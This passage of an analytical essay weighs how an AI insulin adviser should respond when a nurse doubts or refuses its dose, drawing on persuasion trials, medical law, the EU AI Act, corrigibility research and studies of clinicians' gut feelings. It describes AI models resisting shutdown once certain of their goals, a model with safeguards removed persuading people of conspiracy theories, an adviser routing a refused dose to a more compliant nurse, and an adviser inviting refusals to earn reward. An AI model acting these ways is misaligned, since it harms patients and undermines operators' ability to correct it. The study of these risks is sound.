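| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

A person who thought the model was badly wrong about these students would gain almost nothing from being able to move its forecasts by up to 2 percentiles. Yet this allowance worked about as well as one of 10 percentiles, and people who had it moved the forecasts by only 1.33 percentiles on average. Much of their reluctance therefore seems to have come from having no say, rather than from a belief about how far off the forecasts were. Two thirds of the first group had turned the model down even after being told its average error.

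An insulin adviser could use the same idea by offering a range, such as eleven to thirteen units, and letting the nurse choose. This might persuade a nurse who dislikes taking orders from software better than any argument would. But if the patient has thrown up his lunch, the nurse is right to doubt the dose, and settling for eleven units lowers it by only one. The adviser should prompt the nurse for information about the patient before it offers the range, because the offer may remove the reluctance without removing its cause.

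### When waiting does harm

Another reason to argue with a reluctant nurse is that hesitation delays treatment, which can harm the patient even when the nurse ends up giving the right dose. In a cardiac arrest, the chance of survival falls with every minute before treatment.

The earlier example shows roughly when this matters. With a 25% error rate and a correct dose worth 10 points, questioning a hesitant nurse was worthwhile if the burden of asking was below about 5.7 points. A supper dose of insulin loses very little value in three minutes. But if a treatment lost 2 points of value a minute, a three-minute conversation would use up 6 points, and asking would do more harm than good on average.

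However, arguing also takes time. In the best-known trial of persuasion by a language model, the average conversation lasted 8.4 minutes. In an emergency, a long argument is therefore as hard to justify as a long inquiry, and a single question may well be quicker than either. If an adviser warns a nurse about every minute of delay over a supper dose, as if the patient were in cardiac arrest, she may stop believing the warning when it is true.

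### Trials in which argument helped

That trial is also the best evidence that argument can help people who resist it. Psychologists had often described belief in conspiracy theories as nearly immune to facts, because believers supposedly need the theories to feel secure or unique. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier attempts had used weak or generic evidence. They asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed in, explain why, and rate their belief from 0 to 100. They then gave each person's reasons to GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, so that it could answer them directly while arguing against the theory over three rounds of conversation. A control group talked with the model about something unrelated.

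In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group, and 27% of treated participants ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of controls. In the second experiment, belief fell by 12.3 points more in the treatment group. The effect had not faded two months later. It was smaller, about 6 points, among people who rated the theory as most important to their worldview.

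The exact figures are now in some doubt. In 2026 *Science* issued a notice about the paper, and Phelan summarises that notice in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The screening rules in the article didn't match those in the analysis code, and a merging error had put stray rows into the public data. The three researchers reported that their corrected results agree with the originals in direction, significance and size. In September 2026 they added corrected files to the study's public archive, *Data from* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). According to the archive, the main analyses include 2,044 people and the reduction is still about 20%.

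The finding looks solid. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said he and his students had reproduced it in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people, and the effect survived most of the changes. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found that it also held when participants thought the AI was human. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues got a similar result with one of Anthropic's Claude models in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*. Newer trials suggest the method also works on emerging conspiracy theories, as Uko (2026) reports in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*.

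Changing what people do is harder. *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. The parents said their children had not had the vaccine against human papillomavirus, which can cause cervical and throat cancers, or weren't sure. On average, they rated their likelihood of vaccinating within a year at 27 out of 100. One group read government health material for at least three minutes. Two others spent at least three minutes with a chatbot that encouraged vaccination and had been given each parent's main reason for not vaccinating. A fourth group got neither.

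| | Immediate rise in intention, in standard deviations | Effect on intention at 45 days |
|---|---|---|
| Government material | 0.53 | Modest |
| Chatbot, standard style | 0.48 | None |
| Chatbot, short conversational messages | 0.33 | None |

None of the three raised the number of parents who reported that their child had been vaccinated. More parents also dropped out of the two chatbot groups, where 72 started the session but left before the main question, compared with 9 in the reading group and 11 in the group that got nothing. Some of the 72 may have left because they disliked being argued with, though boredom would look the same in the data.

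This result is better evidence for giving reasons than for arguing. A page of health information did at least as well as a chatbot, even though only the chatbot could respond to parents' objections. The standard chatbot produced about 820 words per conversation while parents in the chatbot groups typed about 63, so the conversations were mostly one-sided.

### When the doubter is right

In both trials, the researchers chose in advance which side the AI would argue for, and had good evidence for their choice. An adviser talking to a hesitant nurse doesn't know whether this is one of the 190 cases or one of the other 30, so it matters a great deal whether argument works better on people who are wrong than on people who are right.

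Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked 1,092 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed then argued either against the theory or for it. Belief fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 points when it argued for it. GPT-4o with its safeguards in place was about as persuasive in both directions.

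People also rated the misleading AI's arguments as stronger and its manner as more collaborative, and their trust in AI rose more. A hospital therefore couldn't tell from nurses' satisfaction whether its AI adviser was correcting or misleading them. People's openness to AI arguments doesn't depend on accuracy either. Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, describes experiments in which people who read the same text were more receptive to its opposing view when they thought an AI had written it.

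Honesty made a large difference. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, its case for the conspiracy theories raised belief by just 4.6 points, while its case against them still reduced belief by 11.0. (A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to argue for the theories.)

Suppose the adviser on the invented ward argues with all 220 hesitant nurses and persuades half of those who are right and half of those who are wrong. Then 95 patients get a correct dose they would have missed, and 15 get a wrong dose that a nurse was about to stop. If honest arguments persuaded the nurses who were right only about 40% as often as those who were wrong, roughly the proportion in the GPT-4o experiment, the number of wrong doses would fall from 15 to about 6.

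That improvement may not carry over to the ward, because the truth rule worked by stopping the model from making claims it could identify as false. An adviser with no record of the lost lunch can truthfully tell the nurse that twelve units fits the patient's last three readings, even though the dose is wrong. Only the nurse can supply the missing information, and a longer argument gives her less opportunity to do so.

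Repeating the case more urgently is even harder to justify, because it adds no evidence and can talk an operator out of a correct doubt, as happened with two junior doctors in Festor and colleagues' simulated ward.

Dietvorst and colleagues point out that people use algorithms more willingly if they don't see them err, and a hospital could take this as a reason to hide the adviser's past mistakes from its nurses. Whether or not this counts as manipulation, it would defeat the purpose. Nurses would hesitate less over good doses, but they would also lose the chance to learn which patients the adviser tends to get wrong.

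An AI adviser can make an honest case for its dose in a few seconds: "Twelve units fits his last three readings. About one in twenty of my doses turns out wrong, usually because something isn't on the chart. Has anything changed since lunch?" If the nurse checks and finds nothing, she has a better reason to give the dose. But she might find that the patient has vomited, which would give the adviser a better reason to change its recommendation.

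## The case that an operator's "no" holds whatever it shows

Suppose the nurse hears the adviser's honest case for twelve units, goes back to the bedside, finds nothing new and still says no. If her reluctance matters only as evidence, it now counts for less, because she has ruled out the most likely explanation for it. The adviser then has a stronger case for arguing with her. On a third view, however, the decision belongs to the nurse, so her "no" stands even if it is probably a mistake.

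This claim is about who decides, so data on how often nurses are right can't refute it. Its supporters can draw on medical ethics, European law and AI safety research, which support it for rather different reasons.

### Refusing treatment

Doctors in many countries must respect a competent adult's refusal of treatment even when they are sure the decision is wrong. Informed refusal, the counterpart of informed consent, means that the patient declines a treatment knowing what it offers and what refusing it risks.

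In *Re C*, an English case from 1993, a 68-year-old man with paranoid schizophrenia had gangrene in his foot. His surgeon gave him about a 15% chance of surviving without an amputation, but he refused one. He survived with other treatment, then asked the High Court to forbid the hospital to amputate in future without his written consent. The judge agreed because the man could take in, believe and weigh the information about his treatment, and the ruling didn't depend on his having been right about his foot.

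A year earlier, in *Re T*, the Court of Appeal had said that a competent patient may refuse treatment for irrational or unknown reasons, or for no reason at all, so a refusal based only on unease would also be valid.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) uses a doctor and her patient to explain what similar deference would mean for an AI system. Dr. Betty is confident that Allan, who is bed-ridden but alert, should have an anaesthetic to help him sleep, but she may still have to leave the choice to him. A deferential AI system would likewise leave some decisions to people even when it believed it knew better than they did what was right or what they would later prefer.

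But the nurse's position differs somewhat from Allan's, because he has a say over his own body and she is refusing to do something to someone else's. Whatever authority she has comes from her job.

### The right to override in EU law

The EU's AI Act protects the operator's "no" through rules on how AI systems are designed. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's online text, covers high-risk systems, meaning AI that could seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. Providers must build these systems so that the people overseeing them can decide, in any particular situation, not to use them, or to "disregard, override or reverse the output". The article doesn't require overseers to give a reason. They must also be able to stop the system and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output, which the article treats as a particular concern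 for systems that make recommendations to people.

These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* set them to start on 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. An insulin adviser would probably fall into the second group, as a medical device. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their designs change significantly. Those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their designs stay the same.

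Article 14 supports the authority view only up to a point. Its stated aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so it lets operators override the system in order to protect the people the system affects. If research showed that overrides harmed more patients than they helped, that aim would be a reason to restrict overrides. By contrast, the man in *Re C* would have kept his right to refuse treatment whatever the research showed.

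### Correction that doesn't depend on doubt

AI safety researchers call a system's acceptance of correction "corrigibility". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute introduced the idea in a 2014 paper, which defines a corrigible system as one that cooperates with "what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". Such a system cooperates even if its creators are mistaken about what needs correcting.

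*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* lists the original requirements, which include shutting down when told to and having no incentive to prevent that order or bring it about. For an adviser, this would mean accepting the nurse's refusal and not steering her toward or away from it.

The usual reason for wanting such a system is that the AI may be wrong without having any sign that it is. Askell and colleagues give this reason for asking Claude, for now, to put human oversight ahead of its own ethical judgement, though they mainly mean oversight by Anthropic, not by a user such as the nurse.

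*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported in November that executives at Meta and OpenAI were objecting to the view, common inside Anthropic, that people should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said, however, that people will want to stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, and that he distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task. Axios stood by its story.

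### When the machine stops being unsure

The robot in the off-switch game defers too, but only because it is unsure and the human's choice tells it something. Critics argue that this kind of deference runs out. They call the difficulty the problem of fully updated deference, "updated" meaning that the machine has revised its beliefs in light of all the evidence it can get. The argument goes like this:

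1. A machine is unsure what people want. When someone reaches for the off switch, it lets her, because she knows something it doesn't.
2. Her choices teach it what she wants, and eventually it has learned all it expects to learn from her.
3. After that her orders tell it nothing new, so its uncertainty no longer gives it a reason to obey them.
4. If it has learned correctly, this may do no harm. If it has learned wrongly, it acts on its mistake and puts her objections down to human error.
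5. A machine that can foresee all this has a reason to resist shutdown now, so that it can finish learning and then act.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the argument with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is sure that it should make paperclips but unsure of the colour, and this uncertainty seems to give it a reason to let people stop it. Instead it asks them for the colour, learns that it is red, and starts making red paperclips.

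An insulin adviser can have the same problem just by being overconfident. With the earlier payoffs of +10 and −20 and a nurse who judges correctly 90% of the time, deferring to her has a higher expected payoff than going ahead when the chance of a wrong dose is 20%. The advantage shrinks as the adviser's estimate of that chance falls, and below 1 in 19, or about 5.3%, going ahead looks better.

Now suppose the adviser estimates a 1% chance that the dose is wrong because its records leave out missed meals, while the true figure is still 20%. The nurse says no. The adviser takes her refusal into account, raises its estimate to about 8%, and keeps pressing. The real chance, given her refusal, is about 69%. The adviser has calculated correctly and treated her refusal as evidence, as the evidence view requires, but its estimate is still badly wrong.

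### The reply from the uncertainty side

Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and worked on the off-switch game, answered in the same 2022 article that a machine could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had ruled out the true one from the start. In his view, a machine that gives every possible goal some chance of being the right one would stay unsure, act cautiously and ask permission. It would also need permission to stay on and keep learning, unless this was guaranteed to be harmless. If it settled on a goal very slightly different from the right one, people might still get 99.9% of what they wanted, probably far more than they could achieve unaided.

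Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI replied that the machine would stop consulting people once it expected to learn nothing more worth the effort, even if it was still quite unsure. He also doubts that anyone knows how to write a rule for learning human values that would get anywhere close to them. A machine with a perfect rule would not need correction, but if one line of code were missing, nobody would be able to correct it.

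*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* identifies the crux as whether a machine could form a wrong picture of what people want that no further evidence would fix. Carey argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that this could realistically happen. Reasoning about every possible world and set of values would take far too much computation, so designers will use shortcuts, and some will be faulty.

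Carey's point seems right, at least for insulin advisers. Nobody will build one that accounts for everything that might happen to a patient between lunch and supper. An unjustifiably confident estimate is an ordinary software fault that can occur in systems far short of superintelligence.

### A rule outside the calculation

Carey also shows what a fixed rule can add. In his example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal chances. Only the human knows which. One robot in ten has a sign error in its code, so it values the −50 outcome at +54. The risky action then always looks better to it. Because the robot assumes that the human nearly always gives the best order, it can explain her objection only as a rare mistake.

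The faulty robot causes the disaster in 5% of games, which lowers the average result by 2.5 points. No game is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the human does. An off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot ignores it. But if the designers hard-code the robot to shut down on command, the human can order the safe action and stop any robot that takes the risky one. She gets 1 point from each of the nine sound robots and 0 from the faulty one, an average of 0.9.

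An adviser could follow a similar rule and stop arguing for the dose after a clear refusal, whatever the estimate. This would protect the nurse when the adviser calculates 8% and the true figure is 69%, but it would also protect refusals that are mistakes.

The rule also fails if Carey's robot finds a path that never passes the switch, because the faulty version takes that path and the average turns negative again. Rewarding the robot for shutting down doesn't solve this, because even a sound robot will shut down and do nothing useful if the reward is large enough. An adviser rewarded for accepting refusals might similarly learn to invite them, perhaps by making weak cases for good doses.

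Other researchers want to build acceptance of correction into the machine's goals or training. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Elliott Thornley's proposal for an agent that has no preference between running for a shorter or a longer time, and so could accept shutdown even if it were certain of its goals. It also describes Paul Christiano's idea that training could make deference stable by rewarding it and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown. But the paper still counts designing an agent that stays indifferent to correction as an unsolved problem, twelve years after MIRI called the field wide open.

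*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes how to rewrite a goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts updates, and reports that the method works even when applied only through a model's instructions. It also warns that an agent can do significant damage before anyone can request a correction. An adviser that obeyed every refusal could do harm in the same way, by persuading the nurse to agree before she decided to refuse.

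### A hesitation is not yet a decision

A nurse who says "I'm not sure about this one" hasn't refused anything, so a rule that her "no" stands gives the adviser no guidance at that point.

If the adviser treats her hesitation as a refusal and switches to eight units the moment she wavers, it acts on a choice she never made. Pressing her can also take the decision away from her, by producing a "yes" that isn't really hers. In *Re T*, the judges set aside a 20-year-old's refusal of a blood transfusion, partly because they found that her mother's influence had overborne her will. Consent obtained that way would be just as suspect.

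While the nurse is deciding, the default determines whether the patient gets the insulin. A surgeon needs a "yes", so a patient who answers "I don't know" doesn't have the operation. The insulin also stays in the syringe until the nurse injects it, so her hesitation is a temporary "no". A pump that delivers the dose unless someone stops it would turn the same hesitation into a "yes". Festor and colleagues' simulated ward had the same default as the pump, so a physician who wanted a second opinion but didn't stop the dose would have let it through.

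Article 14 sets a default for one kind of system. When AI identifies people at a distance from biometric data, such as their faces, the organisation using it may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. A reviewer who feels uneasy doesn't have to reject the match or explain the feeling. Withholding confirmation is enough, at least until someone else gives it. (EU or national law can waive the requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.)

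A default gives the operator time, but the adviser still has to use it. The operator's authority is also a reason to spend that time asking questions, because a nurse who hasn't worked out what bothers her can't easily decide. A question such as "Has he eaten today?" helps her exercise her authority and helps the adviser check the dose.

### Giving reasons after a refusal

Medical law suggests that the adviser should still explain the risks of refusing after the nurse says no. In *Truman v. Thomas* (1980), a woman had put off a smear test for years and died of cervical cancer at 30. Her doctor had respected her refusal but had not told her what could happen if she went without the test, which she needed to know to make an informed choice. The Supreme Court of California held that a doctor who recommends a test must explain the important risks of refusing it.

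By that standard, the adviser should tell the nurse what it expects to happen without the insulin and when to recheck the patient's blood sugar. If the next reading is much higher, the adviser should tell her, because this new fact might change her mind.

### Operators who answer to others

A nurse who refuses to give a patient insulin risks someone else's health, unlike a patient who refuses it for himself. If the patient wants the dose and his doctor has prescribed it, the nurse's refusal can't be the final decision on his treatment.

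Adam Hart refused to start the fluids himself, but a physician decided what the woman with the dialysis catheter would receive. An operator can have a strong claim to refuse an act she thinks is wrong, but a much weaker claim to stop everyone else from doing it. Likewise, an officer who rejects a target that an AI system proposes may have to justify the decision to a commander, and one who approves it may have to answer for the deaths.

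An override can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to accuracy. A recruiter who overrules an AI system's shortlist to remove applicants with foreign names is breaking discrimination law in many countries, even if the system has the controls that Article 14 requires. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* likewise warns that too much deference to humans could lead to catastrophic errors, and suggests experiments to find the right balance between deference and autonomy.

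So the adviser may have to tell someone else about a refusal. The doctor who prescribed the insulin needs to know that the patient didn't get it. The adviser can openly tell the nurse, "I'll record that you held the dose and let his doctor know." If it quietly sent the same recommendation to a more compliant nurse instead, it would get round the first nurse's refusal, much as Carey's robot got round its off switch.

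## Does unease predict that something is wrong?

If the nurse's "no" is final whether or not it is evidence of a problem, her authority doesn't depend on how often her doubts are correct. But anyone who wants the AI adviser to treat her unease as evidence, or to talk her out of it, needs to know how often they are. Researchers have mostly studied this without an AI adviser. They record when a doctor, nurse or parent feels that something is wrong with a patient, then track what happens to the patient.

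### Doctors' gut feelings about sick children

The strongest result for doctors comes from Flanders, in Belgium. In 2004, family doctors and community paediatricians there filled in a form about each child they saw with a new illness. They recorded their clinical impression, meaning whether the history and examination pointed to something serious, and separately any gut feeling that something was wrong, even if they weren't sure why. *Clinicians’ gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) reported what happened to 3,890 of these children. Hospitals admitted 21 of them with a serious infection, most often pneumonia.

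Doctors had judged the illness not serious in 3,369 cases. Six of those children had a serious infection after all:

| | Serious infection | No serious infection |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor had a gut feeling | 2 | 44 |
| Doctor had no gut feeling | 4 | 3,319 |

The doctors felt uneasy about 33% of the children with a serious infection and 1.3% of the others, which gives a likelihood ratio of 25.5. Acting on every gut feeling could have caught two of the six missed cases, with 44 false alarms. That is worthwhile if a false alarm means a second look at the child, but much less so if it means a hospital stay.

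The ratio depends on just two children, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 7.9 to 82. Doctors also referred children more often when they had a gut feeling, and hospital tests may have found infections that would otherwise have cleared up unnoticed. Even with a ratio of 25.5, only 2 of the 46 gut feelings were correct, because so few of these children were seriously ill. Van den Bruel and colleagues want a doctor who has a gut feeling to examine the child fully, ask a more experienced colleague and tell the parents what to watch for. They don't recommend treating a child because of the feeling alone.

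The likelihood ratios were much lower in two later studies. *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling* (Urbane, Gaidule-Logina and colleagues, 2019) studied 162 children with fever at a hospital emergency department in Riga, Latvia. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* (Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues, 2018) followed 8,394 children with coughs and respiratory infections at 244 general practices in England. The second paper doesn't give a likelihood ratio, but its counts imply one of about 1.9 for hospital admission within 30 days.

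| Setting | Share of children who gave the clinician a gut feeling | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium, primary care | 3% | 22.4 (all children) |
| Latvia, emergency department | 26% | 3.1 |
| England, primary care | 20% | About 1.9 |

Much of the gap may come from how readily clinicians report a gut feeling. The English clinicians reported one for 20% of the children who stayed out of hospital. Even if they had felt uneasy about every child who was later admitted, the ratio could not have exceeded 100 divided by 20, or 5. In Belgium the maximum was about 36. If an operator is uneasy about one case in five, her unease can't be a very strong sign that something is wrong, however good her instincts are.

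Turnbull and colleagues suspect that their clinicians used "gut feeling" to mean any significant illness. So they also looked at the 3% of children whose clinician had a gut feeling but rated the illness as mild, which is closer to the Belgian definition. These children were no more likely than others to be admitted to hospital, but there were too few of them to rule out a large effect.

In Riga, the ratio was 4.9 for certified paediatricians and 2.4 for doctors still in training, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. Urbane and colleagues describe gut feeling as "not significantly predictive". That seems too harsh, since the interval for their overall ratio of 3.1 is 1.9 to 5.1, which excludes 1. They suggest that gut feeling works less well in an emergency department because the doctors have usually never met the child and can't tell what is normal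 for that child.

The researchers also asked whether doctors felt reassured, meaning that they expected the illness to pass on its own. Of the children whose doctors felt reassured, 4% had a serious bacterial infection, compared with 19% of those whose doctors merely had no gut feeling of alarm. An AI adviser could use the same distinction, because a nurse who says "yes, that looks right" gives it better evidence than a nurse who says nothing.

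Results for adults are closer to the lower ratios. *Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value* covered 1,487 patients of 155 Spanish family doctors. The doctors felt alarmed in 22% of all consultations and in 59% of those with patients who were diagnosed with cancer within two months, a ratio of roughly 2.7.

### Unease about facts already in the chart

Turnbull and colleagues tested, in their English patients, what a clinician's gut feeling that something is wrong adds to the information in a patient's chart, which an AI adviser may already have. Hospitals admitted 1.8% of the children about whom a clinician had a gut feeling and 0.7% of the rest. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of an outcome in two groups and equals 1 when they don't differ, was 2.47. It fell to 1.11, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.89, after the researchers adjusted for other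 facts, such as the child's age, temperature and breathing.

Wheezing and skin that sucks in around the ribs with each breath accounted for most of this. The clinicians seem to have felt uneasy largely because of signs they had just recorded. In Riga, too, doctors had ticked at least one recognised warning sign, such as drowsiness or fast breathing, in 21 of the 23 cases where their gut feeling was correct.

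If an adviser already has the wheeze on record and then raises its estimate again because the doctor is uneasy about it, it counts the wheeze twice. If nobody has recorded the wheeze, the doctor's unease can serve as evidence of it. How useful the unease is can therefore depend on what the adviser has in its records. Nobody charted the lost lunch in the earlier example, so unease could add information there.

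People can still give their gut feelings too much weight. The English clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 82% of the children who gave them a gut feeling and 26% of the others. The odds of a prescription were still nearly six times higher after adjustment for symptoms and severity, although the feeling added no information about the child's health.

On hospital wards, unease does seem to add something to the chart. Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, used records of 63,285 intensive care admissions at 208 US hospitals. They inferred nurses' concern from how often they recorded observations, and tried to predict death or cardiac arrest 12 hours ahead. When a standard score based on vital signs raised an alarm, it was right 12% of the time. A model that used both vital signs and recording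 frequency was right 26% of the time, and caught slightly more of the patients who deteriorated. (Recording frequency is an imperfect measure of worry, since hospital rules may require more checks on sicker patients.)

*Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* supports the same conclusion. Messages between hospital staff predicted deterioration only modestly by themselves, but combining them with an existing risk score predicted it better than either did alone.

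### Worried parents and carers

In Belgium, the odds that a doctor had a gut feeling were 36 times higher if the parents thought the illness was unlike any the child had had before. Much of the doctors' unease may therefore have come from the parents. If a nurse and a patient's daughter both express doubts, an AI adviser should likewise check whether one got the doubt from the other before counting them as two pieces of evidence.

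In *The Role of Parental Concerns in the Recognition of Sepsis in Children*, Harley, Latour and Schlapbach (2019) found only one study that had measured how accurate parents' concern was. That study used the same group of Belgian children and estimated a likelihood ratio of about 14 for serious infection. In Riga, the ratio was 1.4. About two thirds of the parents there said the illness was different from earlier ones, as would be expected of parents who had just brought a child to a hospital.

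In a much larger study, staff at a Melbourne children's emergency department and on its wards asked the accompanying adult, "Are you worried your child is getting worse?" before each set of vital signs. Mills, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *When a parent is worried that their child is getting worse, listen!*, report that 6.9% of the children with a worried carer went into intensive care, compared with 1.8% of the others. These percentages cover the 24,239 visits with at least one recorded answer, out of 73,845 eligible visits, and imply a likelihood ratio of about 2.6.

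Publicity for the study used the unadjusted comparison. Monash University's *Research finds a parent's intuition for their child's health* quotes Mills as saying that children of worried parents were around four times more likely to need intensive care. Don't Forget the Bubbles' *Are You Worried Your Child Is Getting Worse?*, an appraisal on a website for children's doctors, also gives the adjusted result. Adjusting for age, vital signs, urgency on arrival and other factors lowered the odds ratio from 4.04 to 1.72 (confidence interval 1.40 to 2.11).

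An adjusted odds ratio of 1.72 is modest but useful, because it reflects what the carer's worry adds to measurements the hospital already had. HealthDay's *Caregiver concern can be key to identifying critical illness in hospitalized children* (2025) gives lower adjusted odds ratios for vital signs, at 1.12 for an abnormal heart rate and 1.26 for an abnormal breathing rate.

However, where a child had both a worried carer and abnormal vital signs, the worry came first in only 19% of cases, by a median of about seven hours. In the rest, the carer may have been reacting to the same changes that staff were measuring, or to the staff's alarm. Bernardino Oliva Fanlo, a family doctor who researches hunches in medicine, noted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Parents' intuition helps anticipate the severity of illness in hospitalised children* (2025) that the children of worried carers had worse vital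 signs than the others.

Similar results hold for older adults, though the effect is smaller. Park, Crabtree and colleagues (2026), in *Patient or caregiver concerns for clinical deterioration are associated with critical illness*, studied 32,962 emergency visits by people aged 65 and over in which staff asked patients or carers the same question. Worry was associated with higher odds of intensive care (adjusted odds ratio 1.21) and death (1.44).

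Staff in Melbourne routinely asked carers whether they were worried, rather than leaving families to call for a review themselves, as some schemes do. Fewer than 5% of the answers were "yes", so the question doesn't seem to have produced many alarms. According to Monash Health's *Trust the parents*, the hospital group now monitors carers' concern as a vital sign.

### Worried nurses

Nurses produced some of the highest ratios. In *The fifth vital sign?*, Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) asked nurses on four adult units at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota to score their worry about each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of a shift, and again whenever their worry changed. They collected scores for 31,159 patient-shifts (one patient during one shift).

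On an average day, a patient had a 0.15% chance of moving to intensive care. The chance rose with the strength of the worry, to 2.6% after a score of 3 or 4 (likelihood ratio 17.8) and 5.8% after a score of 4 (likelihood ratio 40.4).

Independent reviewers, who didn't know the scores, examined 492 cases that nurses had flagged as possible deterioration and agreed with the nurses in 77% of them. They agreed with 68% of the flags from first-year nurses and 79% of those from more experienced nurses.

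These scores didn't measure unease alone, though. A score of 2 or more meant the nurse believed the patient was getting worse, and she may have had good reasons. Romero-Brufau and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate intuition from analysis. Byrne, Massey and colleagues (2025) note in *When Nurses Worry* that hospitals treat nurses' worry as a reason to call for help when other signs look normal, although it isn't always clear what worry means.

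Nurses can often give some reason for their worry. *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* sorted 37 signs and symptoms behind such worry into ten groups, and found that nurses frequently described worry before vital signs had changed. The review could draw only on retrospective studies, in which nurses who know the outcome may remember being more worried than they were.

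### What a slow answer can mean

Hospital staff rarely give their doubts a score, and the first sign an adviser gets may be a pause. Psychologists often explain decision time with a model in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. If v is the strength of the evidence, a is the height of the threshold and the noise is set at 1, the average time to decide is

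(a ÷ v) × tanh(a × v)

where tanh is a function that climbs from 0 and levels off at 1. The share of correct decisions is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2av)). Three invented cases, involving two nurses, show why slowness is hard to read:

| | Evidence (v) | Threshold (a) | Average time | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear case, ordinary nurse | 2 | 1 | 0.48 | 98% |
| Close case, ordinary nurse | 0.5 | 1 | 0.92 | 73% |
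| Clear case, cautious nurse | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | Over 99.9% |

The ordinary nurse takes about twice as long on a close case as on a clear one, so her pause is a sign of doubt. But the cautious nurse is just as slow on a case she gets right almost every time.

Laboratory work supports the link between slowness and doubt. Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, showed that people who choose quickly tend to have stronger preferences, and that a slow choice is more likely to be reversed when the person faces the same options again. Kiani, Corthell and Shadlen (2014), in *Choice certainty is informed by both evidence and decision time*, had people judge which way a cloud of dots was moving. The longer a judgment took, the less certain people were of it.

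Other people can learn from these delays. In *Using Response Times to Infer Others' Private Information* (Frydman and Krajbich, 2022), participants guessed in turn, each with a private clue and a view of the earlier guesses. People in such games often copy a run of wrong guesses. When participants could also see how long the earlier players had taken, they broke away from wrong runs more often, because a slow guess suggested that the player's private clue had contradicted that guess.

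A nurse on a ward may also pause because she is reading the screen or a colleague has interrupted her. People tend to slow down just after making a mistake, so her pause over this dose may come from an error with the previous patient. An adviser could account for some of this by comparing her pace with her usual one, since a ten-second pause is better evidence from a nurse who normally takes three seconds than from one who always takes ten. Even then, a long pause shows at most that she found the decision hard, which can happen when the recommendation is right.

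### When intuition deserves weight

How much weight an operator's unease deserves depends on how she came by it. Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgment, while Gary Klein studied experts such as fire commanders, whose snap decisions were often good. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting an intuition. The environment must be regular enough for cues to predict what will happen, and the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through practice and feedback. Her confidence is a poor guide, because people can be very sure of intuitions that meet neither condition.

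In one of their examples, nurses who cared for premature babies could spot dangerous infections before the blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how, but when researchers took them through particular cases, they named cues, including some that weren't in the medical literature. People who feel uneasy may therefore have reasons that they could explain if asked in the right way.

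These conditions help explain the mixed findings about experience. Romero-Brufau and colleagues point out that nurses watch the same patients for hours and quickly learn whether a worry was justified. A family doctor may see a child for a few minutes and never hear how the illness ended. In Belgium, senior doctors had fewer gut feelings than junior ones, and theirs were no more accurate. In England, experienced clinicians had more gut feelings, but Turnbull and colleagues found no sign that experience made those feelings more accurate. They stress that good intuition needs good feedback as well as years of practice.

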